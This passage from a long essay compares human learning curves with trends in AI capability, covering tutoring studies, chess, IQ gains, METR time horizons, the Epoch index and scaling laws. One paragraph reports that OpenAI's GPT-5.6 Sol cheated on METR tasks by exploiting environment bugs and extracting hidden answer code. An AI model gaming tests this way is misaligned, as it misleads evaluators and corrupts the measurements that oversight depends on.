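There are signs that learning slows with practice. In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) refitted the model to 26 of the 27 datasets. When they kept only each student's first ten attempts at each skill, the average learning rate rose in 18 of the 20 datasets that allowed the comparison, with a median increase of 18%. In all nine datasets where they could compare practice sequences of up to ten attempts with longer ones, the estimated rate was higher in the short sequences. In one online computing course, it was 0.157 log-odds per attempt in the short sequences and 0.013 in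 the long ones.

Learning that slows down even in log-odds would produce this pattern. But the pattern could also arise because many tutoring programs let students move on once they have mastered a skill, so students who are stuck may supply a large share of the long sequences. Lee and colleagues do not decide between these explanations.

The choice of horizontal axis also matters. When Koedinger and colleagues replaced the number of practice opportunities with the calendar time since a student first met a skill, calendar time gave the best fit in only one of the 20 datasets that allowed the test. A student who practises twice as often therefore moves along the line about twice as fast, and a student who stops practising stops improving, or forgets. Charts of AI models usually have calendar years on the horizontal axis, so adding a human line requires an assumption about how many hours a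 week the person practises.

The 0.1 figure also comes from good teaching conditions. In Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, one of the researchers, Paulo Carvalho, explains that students in these systems answer questions and get immediate feedback.

Progress can be much slower elsewhere. Wei, Wang and Song (2026), in *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education*, analysed nearly 2.5 million notes sung by 1,074 learners in China. On their first attempt at a pitch, the singers were right 65.6% of the time, almost exactly where Koedinger's typical student starts. By the thirtieth repetition they had reached only 72.7%. This gain of about 0.012 log-odds per repetition is roughly an eighth of the rate in the tutoring data. Part of the difference may come from the method, because Wei and colleagues averaged over all singers at each repetition,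 and those who repeat a note thirty times may not be typical.

### Differences between learners

Representing human learning with a single line also assumes that people learn at similar rates. If they don't, machines could outpace the average learner long before they outpace the fastest.

Koedinger and colleagues had hoped to identify fast learners and study what they do differently, but they found hardly any. A student at the 25th percentile for learning rate needed 7.9 practice opportunities to reach 80%, and one at the 75th needed 6.9. When students were ranked by initial knowledge instead, those at the same percentiles needed 13.1 and 3.7. The researchers concluded that gaps in achievement come from differences in opportunities to learn. They also wrote that anyone with good conditions and enough practice will master advanced calculus.

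Other researchers have found the same pattern using the same kind of model. In *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"* (2024), Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali used records of more than 15,000 students from MATHia, a mathematics tutoring program made by the company they work for. Students again differed little in learning rate within each of six topics. The average rate varied much more between topics, from 0.16 to 0.48 log-odds per opportunity. The researchers warned that the model is very new and that its estimates of average starting levels were surprisingly imprecise. *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026) reports an average rate of only 0.066 for 7,161 students, again with little variation between students. The measured rate seems to depend more on the topic and the program than on the student.

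Justin Skycak, who has taught calculus to 13-year-olds in an accelerated programme, argues in *Critique of Paper* that the rates are not that similar. He estimates that a student at the 75th percentile learns twice as fast per opportunity as one at the 25th. That is hard to reconcile with the 7.9 and 6.9 opportunities that Koedinger and colleagues report, a ratio of 1.14, though figures pooled over 27 datasets need not agree exactly.

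His other, stronger objection is that the model measures learning only after the lecture or reading, so whatever a student learns from the explanation counts as "initial knowledge". Suppose one student grasps an explanation at once, starts at 75% and needs three or four problems to reach 80%. Another grasps half of it, starts at 55% and needs thirteen. A teacher would say that the first student learned faster. In the model, both have a learning rate of just under 0.1, and the difference between them counts as initial knowledge.

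Skycak also describes a boy he taught for an hour a week, who solved about 400 calculus problems and got the top mark in an American college-level exam. Pupils in his school programme solved about 4,000 problems and averaged 3.6 out of 5. One exceptional pupil with a private tutor proves little about people in general, but the model could wrongly attribute such a result to prior knowledge.

The reanalysis by Lee and colleagues casts doubt on the estimate. In the original data, one student's learning rate might come from five attempts at a skill and another's from three hundred. The longest sequences of attempts also strongly influence the estimate. In one college course, the 16% of sequences longer than ten attempts supplied 80% of the observations. When Lee and colleagues capped every sequence at ten attempts, the estimated spread of learning rates rose by a median of 118%, while the spread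 of initial knowledge hardly changed.

They stress that this does not prove that students learn at very different rates, since the capped data are no more reliable than the full data. So nobody yet knows how much people's learning rates differ under the same conditions.

### Learning over years

The everyday idea that learning is linear is most plausible across a whole education, which consists of thousands of skills. Suppose a student completes 35 practice opportunities a day and needs seven to master each new skill. She masters five skills a day, or 25 in a school week. The number of skills she has mastered rises in a straight line, even though her accuracy on each one levels off as she practises.

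A person's learning stays linear only if they forget nothing, later skills are no harder than earlier ones, and what they already know doesn't help them learn the next thing. The last condition matters most for the comparison with machines, because human learning could also accelerate if knowledge made learning faster.

Prior knowledge does help in one sense. Koedinger's students with high initial knowledge needed 3.7 opportunities to master a skill and those with low initial knowledge needed 13.1, so the same amount of practice would let the first group master more than three times as many skills. But the better-prepared students mostly started ahead and did not improve faster once practice began. Koedinger and colleagues suggest that these students had already practised before anyone was recording, for example by talking about fractions with a parent while making pancakes. They cite an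 earlier experiment in which children and adults practised rotating shapes in their minds. The adults were faster, but the two learning curves match if one assumes that the adults had already had about 2,000 more opportunities to practise.

*Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* examines the same question in chemistry, where students with weak mathematics tend to do badly. The study covers more than 612,000 student interactions with an online course at American two-year colleges. Students who were better at mathematics started ahead on topics that needed it, but they learned at nearly the same rate as everyone else. Both results depend on models that separate initial knowledge from learning rate, so Skycak's objection applies to them too. If a student understands the explanation better because she knows more mathematics, the models would count that advantage as initial knowledge.

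Results from other kinds of study vary widely. *Domain-Specific Prior Knowledge and Learning* (Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues, 2022) combined 8,776 results on how prior knowledge relates to later learning. People who knew more at the start usually still knew more at the end. But the average correlation between prior knowledge and the share of the remaining material that people later learned was close to zero (−0.06), though it could be strongly positive or strongly negative in individual settings. Knowing Spanish, for instance, helps with Italian vocabulary but can also lead a learner to use Spanish words that don't exist in Italian. Prior knowledge therefore sometimes speeds up learning, but there is no general law that human learning compounds.

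Chess ratings allow a test over decades, on a scale that is already a form of log-odds. If players improved linearly, each equal amount of practice would add the same number of rating points. In *Learning Curves in Highly Skilled Chess Players* (2014), Robert Howard examined the careers of 387 skilled players, most of them grandmasters. A power or logarithmic curve fitted the group averages best, so average gains shrank with experience, even though the scale has no ceiling. Individual careers varied greatly, and the exponential formula that had fitted short laboratory tasks so well was usually the worst fit. The players' opponents are also practising, which makes a rating harder to raise than a score on a fixed test.

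The amount of practice needed for expertise also varies greatly. The psychologist Anders Ericsson estimated that high-level expertise takes about 10,000 hours, and claimed that no substantial exceptions were known. *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness, and Starting Age in Chess* (Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli, 2007) reports a survey of 104 Argentine chess players about their practice. Those who became masters needed about 11,000 hours on average, but one needed only about 3,000 and another more than 23,000. The players estimated their hours from memory, so the exact figures are uncertain, but memory errors would have to be very large to explain an eightfold difference.

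### Generations and shared knowledge

Each line so far has tracked people through their own practice. People sometimes defend the idea of slow, linear human progress instead by comparing one generation with another.

The Flynn effect, named after the political scientist James Flynn, is the rise in average scores on intelligence tests during the twentieth century. Test publishers reset the average to 100 whenever they update a test, which hides the rise, but it shows up when people from different decades answer the same questions. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek's *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (2015) combined results from nearly four million people in 31 countries and found that overall scores rose by about 2.8 points per decade. Scores rose by 4.1 points per decade on tests of reasoning with unfamiliar problems, but by only 2.1 on tests of acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary.

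A steady gain of 2.8 IQ points per decade is linear, but the trend has not lasted everywhere. In *Flynn Effect and Its Reversal Are Both Environmentally Caused* (2018), Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg studied Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991 and found that scores rose until the men born in the mid-1970s, then fell. They found the same rise and fall among brothers, so a change in which families had children cannot explain it.

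The Flynn effect is weak evidence about learning. It compares 18-year-olds in one year with different 18-year-olds in another, and the later group could score higher without having learned faster. They may have spent more years at school, been healthier as children, or had more practice with the abstract puzzles in IQ tests. The gains were also smallest on the tests closest to what people ordinarily mean by having learned something. An IQ score gives a person's position relative to other people, so a steady rise in points doesn't show that ability grew by equal amounts.

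Science is a better candidate for collective learning, because later generations can build on what earlier ones wrote down. Its output has grown roughly exponentially. *Growth Rates of Modern Science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2021) estimates from four large databases that the number of publications has grown by an average of 4.1% a year since the beginnings of modern science, doubling about every 17 years. The rate changed several times, for example with industrialisation and the Second World War, so a single exponential curve is only an approximation.

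The number of papers scientists publish is a crude measure of how much they learn. Much of its growth comes from there being more scientists, and a paper may repeat an old finding or overturn several. Fortunato, Bergstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Science of Science*, discuss an attempt to measure ideas more directly by counting the distinct phrases in titles and abstracts. By that measure, the range of ideas in science has expanded linearly while the number of papers has grown exponentially. Counting phrases is also crude, since scientists can describe new ideas in old words or give old ideas fashionable new names.

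Whether the growth of science counts as human learning depends on whether the learner is an individual or humanity as a whole. No individual could read more than a small fraction of the literature, and every child still has to learn to read and count from the beginning. But a chart of successive AI models doesn't follow a single learner either. If shared knowledge is the fair comparison, human learning may well be exponential, with a doubling time of about 17 years. As in the earlier worked example, that growth would barely delay AI systems from overtaking humans if the systems' ability doubled much faster on the same scale.

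## Is AI progress over time exponential?

Most claims that AI is improving exponentially now rest on one chart, which shows the time horizons METR has measured for successive frontier models. Both Schrittwieser and O'Neill and colleagues took their seven-month doubling time from it. The strength of this evidence depends on how METR obtains each point and which curve one draws through the points.

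### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper by METR, uses 170 tasks, most in software development and machine learning. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and achieving a thirtyfold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

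The researchers timed skilled professionals, who had about five years of experience on average, on most of the tasks. They defined the length of each task as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. (The geometric mean averages factors instead of amounts, so the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) They estimated the length of the 21 tasks that had no timed attempts.

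Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and software marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Models usually do worse on longer tasks. The researchers described this decline with a logistic formula, which can be written as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t),

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the length of the task and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon. Take a model with h = 60 minutes and β = 0.6. It completes 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. It reaches 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

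The researchers plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. In the original paper, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. It rose from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025).

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR does not use release dates when it estimates the horizons, so the exponential pattern comes from the data rather than the method. The pattern is therefore better evidence of a steady trend than the straight lines that researchers assumed in the tutoring studies.

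METR's researchers also trust the slope of the trend more than any single model's horizon. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. If the collection contains tasks that are easy for models, every model's measured horizon will be too long, but the doubling time will change much less.

### From minutes to hours

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and estimated new horizons for 14 models. The table gives some of these estimates, followed by two later measurements. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's (2026) *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

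| Model | Release | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
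| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | none given |

In March 2026, METR made a correction that lowered the January values for recent models by up to 20%, a small change compared with the confidence intervals.

The doubling time depends heavily on the start date of the trend. METR's January update gives 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The next table shows the time horizon each rate would produce after two years, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes.

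| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Resulting horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, original paper | 207 days | 12-fold | 61 hours |
| Since 2019, January 2026 | 196 days | 13-fold | 70 hours |
| Since 2023, January 2026 | 131 days | 48-fold | 250 hours |
| Since 2024, January 2026 | 89 days | 290-fold | 1,570 hours |

At 40 hours a week, 61 hours is a week and a half of work, while 1,570 hours is about nine months. All four trends are exponential, so agreeing that progress is exponential does very little to narrow forecasts for the next two years. The fastest trend is also based on the fewest models. METR gave a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023 but none for the trend since 2024.

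The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. Since 2023, it was 165 days on the old collection and 131 days on the new one, although METR measured mostly the same models. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

Other collections of tasks also show exponential growth, but at different rates. METR's researchers applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and found that the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the method to WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months (about 146 days), close to METR's 131 days. The horizons themselves are several times as long as METR's,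 at 24 minutes for GPT-4 and about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

Ajeya Cotra of METR tested the trend with forecasts she published in January 2026. If the horizon kept doubling slightly less than twice a year, it would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She allowed for recent acceleration and guessed 24 hours. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had been measured at about 12 hours, and she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative.

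Even this result doesn't distinguish the fast trend from the slow one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about two and a half months after Opus 4.5. From a starting point of 320 minutes, a doubling time of 89 days predicts about 9.6 hours for the new model, and a doubling time of 207 days predicts about 6.9 hours. Both predictions fall within the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

### Too few long tasks

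The intervals widen because METR is running out of tasks that models fail. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. Its January collection contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements in that range unstable.

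The journalist Timothy Lee makes the same point about Claude Opus 4.6 in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). He writes that the model solved some of METR's hardest problems, so nobody could say how much better it was than its predecessors or whether the apparent acceleration was real. He quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

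Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the model's estimated horizon is 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats these attempts. METR considers neither figure reliable. They differ by more than four and a half doublings, or about two and a half years of progress on the original trend.

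Forecasters have responded by leaving out the newest models. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to estimate when models will manage tasks that take people a week, a month or a year. Following METR's own fitting rule, it omits every model whose horizon exceeds 16 hours. This is sensible because a bad measurement can change the slope of the fitted line, but it also excludes the only models that could show whether the trend bends above 16 hours.

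METR has not measured a time horizon for every frontier model. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that limited capacity sometimes leads it to delay measurements or skip a release. In September, METR (2026) tested the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 4.6, on only five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model on a limited budget.

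### Does each doubling mean the same amount of progress?

A straight line on METR's chart treats the step from 3 to 30 minutes as equal to the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both multiply the horizon by ten. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. To test whether the two steps are equally hard for models, Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve, shared by all 26 models in the data, and fitted it to the models' successes and failures.

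The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks of 25 minutes were therefore hardly more difficult for models than tasks of 3 minutes, and a small improvement could take a model across the whole range. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Frontier models crossed the flat range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so part of the rapid growth in horizons in those years may reflect the scale used to measure it. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

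A model's measured horizon also depends on whose times are used for the human baseline. METR's researchers gave some of their own programming jobs both to the people who maintained the code and to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long. Models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. If METR measured task length in maintainers' time, a model's horizon on such work would be 5 to 18 times shorter. On the original trend, models would need another 1.3 to 2.4 years to make up the difference.

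In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's benchmark tasks are contrived and that METR timed a very small, biased sample of people, drawn from its researchers' peers. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

Witkin's objection casts more doubt on the level of METR's trend line than on its slope. If the people METR timed all took three times as long as typical experts, every horizon would be three times too long, but the doubling time would be the same. An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the doubling time. If METR rated eight-minute tasks correctly but rated four-hour tasks at eight hours, a series of models that seemed to improve sixtyfold would have improved only thirtyfold, and the true doubling time would be 20% longer than measured. Nobody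 can rule out this kind of error while METR relies on estimates for most of the long tasks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, avoids human times altogether. Like METR's method, it uses item response theory, a branch of statistics that estimates the difficulty of test questions and the ability of the people who answer them from the same set of results. In the simplest version,

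ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty.

Suppose model A scores 50% on one benchmark and model B scores 90%. B's log-odds are 2.2 higher, so its ability is 2.2 units greater. If B scores 50% on a second benchmark, that benchmark must be 2.2 units harder than the first, and A should score about 10% on it. Because B took both benchmarks, both models and both benchmarks can be placed on one scale, even though A never took the second. The index can therefore combine many benchmarks, but Nguyen and Fithian note that its units are harder to interpret than hours of human work.

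The index is an interval scale, like Celsius temperature, so it can show linear growth but not exponential growth. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at about 126, o1 (OpenAI's first reasoning model) at 142 and GPT-5 at 150. Its figures show the best score rising by roughly 14 points a year since September 2024.

This straight line is consistent with METR's exponential curve. In METR's formula, each doubling of the horizon adds the same amount, β, to a model's log-odds of success on every task, so a horizon that doubles at regular intervals produces a straight line on a scale based on log-odds.

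A change in the slope of the index would be more informative than its shape, because it would show that the pace of progress has changed. In autumn 2026, METR looked for such a change at Anthropic, where four METR researchers spent 11 weeks with access to results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on the benchmark index Anthropic uses, they found its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the relation between the index and task length stayed the same throughout, horizons would now double in about half the time.

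A steeper line is not the only pattern that fits. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's chart in several ways. On that reading, the index has recently risen by 29 points a year, which would put the earlier rate at about 15. The data also match a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, together with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

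A single jump would bring all later milestones forward by the same amount, while a steeper slope would bring each one forward by more than the last. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted the most important parts of METR's report, so outsiders cannot examine the evidence properly. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. It also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

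### Could the curve be levelling off?

A logistic curve looks exponential at first, so a good exponential fit doesn't rule out a plateau. METR's original paper compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves and found that the exponential fitted much better, accounting for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Ge, Bastani and Bastani objected in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) that METR had not seriously tested a logistic curve. They fitted one to METR's data on 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, so growth would already have been slowing when they published in February 2026.

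A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so this fit implies a ceiling that can be checked against later models. On the old collection of tasks, which Ge and colleagues used, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. About 103 minutes is therefore a fair estimate for the inflection point on 6 June, which puts the ceiling at about 206 minutes, or just under three and a half hours.

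Claude Opus 4.5, released days after the last model in their data, reached 289 minutes on the same collection of tasks. That is 40% above the logistic curve's ceiling, but the confidence interval runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so the result could be chance. Claude Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence against the curve, although METR measured it on the newer tasks, which gave some models longer horizons. Among the models METR measured on both collections, GPT-5's horizon increased the most, by 55%. Raising the ceiling by 55% gives about 5.3 hours, which is at the very bottom of Claude Opus 4.6's confidence interval. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is 16 hours or more, at least three times that adjusted ceiling. A single logistic curve therefore probably doesn't describe the trend.

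The way Ge and colleagues measured errors helps explain why the curve bent so early. They minimised the squared error in minutes, whereas METR minimised it in the logarithm of minutes. A 20% error is 0.4 seconds for GPT-2 but about 35 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. After squaring, the second error is roughly 27 million times as large as the first, so a fit in raw minutes depends almost entirely on the last few models. By this measure, the logistic curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

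METR's choice isn't neutral either. On a logarithmic scale, mistaking two seconds for four is as bad as mistaking two hours for four, so models from 2019 influence the line as much as recent ones. That suits testing whether a single growth rate describes the whole period, but there is reason to give recent models more weight if the main question is whether growth has slowed recently. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two errors is unfair because the curves were fitted to minimise different things. They also tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

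### Two S-curves in a row

Ge and colleagues' second model has survived better. It separates the ability of a basic language model from the gains that came when companies trained models to reason at length before answering:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

Base ability and reasoning each follow a logistic curve from 0 to 1, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much they contribute. The two parts are multiplied, so the total can keep growing quickly as the first levels off if the second is rising fast enough. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows roughly exponentially at first, then by smaller and smaller factors, and levels off after the last inflection. Kurzweil also expected a long exponential to consist of shorter curves that flatten, but he expected a new curve to follow each one.

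In the fitted model, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Reasoning reaches its inflection point on 6 June 2026. The model and METR's exponential trend give similar forecasts until about 3 July 2026, then diverge.

The measurements that count against the single logistic curve don't help decide between METR's seven-month trend and the two-part model. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both came before July, while the two forecasts were still close together. If anything, their horizons were longer than either forecast predicted, which is as much a problem for METR's trend as for the two-part model.

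Results from after July will not quickly distinguish between the forecasts either. Reasoning is at half its maximum at its inflection, so its contribution can at most double after June 2026. Base ability will be a year and a half past its inflection by then, so it can grow by less than a factor of two. An exponential with a doubling time of 207 days also doubles once between June and the end of 2026. The forecasts may therefore differ by a factor of two or three until well into 2027, while the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 covers a factor of twelve.

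The two-part model is also hard to refute because Ge and colleagues expect progress to level off unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning. If horizons keep doubling, a defender of the model could add a third logistic curve for whatever made that possible. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether such a breakthrough will come, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. Their paper shows that METR's data up to 2025 are consistent with more than one future, but it gives much weaker grounds for expecting a plateau.

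### Longer and messier tasks

METR more than doubled its number of long tasks in January 2026 and added more on 20 November with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes tasks that take people far longer than those in the original collection, and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. This counts against a plateau in the summer of 2026, though the period since July is too short to rule out a gradual slowdown.

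The models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model by trial and error on programming and mathematics because software can check the answers at once. This is much harder for choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

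Weak results on such tasks do not by themselves show slow progress. In its original paper, METR rated its longer tasks for "messiness", based on features such as limited resources and a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at similar rates on the more and less messy halves. However, all those tasks had automatic scoring, so even the messier half was less messy than much office work.

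In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the gap between AI's performance on tests and on real work is growing. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If that continued, task length would take longer to double for real research than for benchmarks, and a forecast based on METR's chart would overstate progress by more every month.

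Four months is a short period for measuring a doubling time, and the tasks may have changed along with the models. METR gives every model the same tasks, but employees choose what to delegate. If they give better models harder work, success rates can stay flat even as ability rises. Naam's data are closer than METR's to the work companies want done, but giving each new model the same set of real research tasks would be a fairer test of whether progress on that work is exponential.

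## Why would progress compound when each gain costs more than the last?

Charts of AI progress over calendar time do not show what each gain cost. Within a single training run, each gain of the same size takes more computation than the last. Progress over calendar time has kept its pace because companies multiply their spending every year and researchers find ways to get more from the same amount of computation. Progress could speed up if AI systems took over part of that research.

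### Inside one training run

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as its size, data or training compute grows. To find one, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Their formula is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. The second and third terms are the extra loss from the model's limited size and limited training data, respectively. A and B scale these terms, while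 α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Halving the data term requires doubling D^0.28, which means multiplying D by 2^(1/0.28), or about 12. The table applies the formula to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The last column converts the loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens.

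| Training tokens | Data term | Total loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 0.163 | 1.937 | 14.4% |
| 17 trillion | 0.082 | 1.855 | 15.6% |
| 198 trillion | 0.041 | 1.814 | 16.3% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.774 | 17.0% |

The first twelvefold increase in text lowers the loss by 0.082, and the second lowers it by 0.041. After that, more text can lower it by at most another 0.041 unless the company also makes the model larger. The part of the loss that depends on the amount of text follows a power law, like the one Newell and Rosenbloom proposed for how long people take to do a task as they practise it.

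A small change in loss can still make a large difference to what a model can do. DeepMind's Chinchilla used the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on over four times as much data. The formula puts Chinchilla's loss less than 3% below Gopher's. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many school and university subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, over seven percentage points more than Gopher. The formula therefore shows diminishing returns in prediction, but not how useful each further gain will be.

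Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected these numbers in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 data points from a chart in the original paper and found that the published values fit them badly. Hoffmann's team had rounded β too much, and their software had stopped searching for the best values too early. The new fit gives β as 0.366, so halving the data term takes about 6.7 times as much data instead of 12. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) estimates β at 0.353 for a different collection of text, which implies about seven times as much data. Returns still diminish under both new estimates, but less steeply than the original paper suggested.

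The formula also has a limited range. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula fits the original data well but becomes less accurate as models get larger than those in the data. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative that had smaller errors in most of the paper's tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company with millions of users may prefer to train a smaller model for longer, because it will be cheaper to run. The formula also covers only the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies now add a stage in which the model learns by trial and error on problems, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scaling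 laws for this stage remain largely unpublished.

### "Exponential" learning in theory

Machine learning theorists use "exponential" and "linear" in a different sense, to describe how fast a learner's error falls as it sees more examples. In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) studied an idealised learner that sees n labelled examples and must find a rule for sorting new cases into two groups. The learner has a set of candidate rules, at least one of which fits the data perfectly or as closely as desired. They proved that, except for trivial sets of rules, the best achievable error falls in one of exactly three ways as n grows.

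Error can fall exponentially with the number of examples n, in proportion to e^(−cn) for some constant c, when the number of candidate rules is finite. Suppose there are 1,000 rules and every wrong one gets at least 10% of cases wrong. The probability that a given wrong rule fits all n examples is at most 0.9ⁿ, so the chance that any wrong rule still fits is below 3% after 100 examples and below one in a million after 200.

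The error can also fall in proportion to 1/n, as when the learner looks for a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as the temperature at which an alloy melts. Doubling the number of random measurements roughly halves the gap around the cut-off. If the learner has to allow for every possible rule, its error still approaches zero, but nobody can guarantee how fast.

"Exponential" here describes an error that shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows, not an ability that grows over the years. The paper calls the 1/n case "linear", although its curve is not a straight line. People whose practice times fitted Heathcote's exponential decay formula were also exponential learners in this sense. The theorem has little bearing on language models because it assumes that some rule can get every answer right. *Universal Rates for Multiclass Learning* (2023) extends the exponential case to problems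 with many categories but keeps that assumption. In ordinary text, several continuations are usually possible, which is why E in the Chinchilla formula is above zero.

### Linear progress from exponential inputs

Diminishing returns within a training run do not imply that progress slows down over the years. Suppose that capability rises by a fixed amount b each time training compute grows tenfold, and that compute grows fivefold a year. After t years,

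capability = a + b × log₁₀(5ᵗ) = a + 0.70 × b × t,

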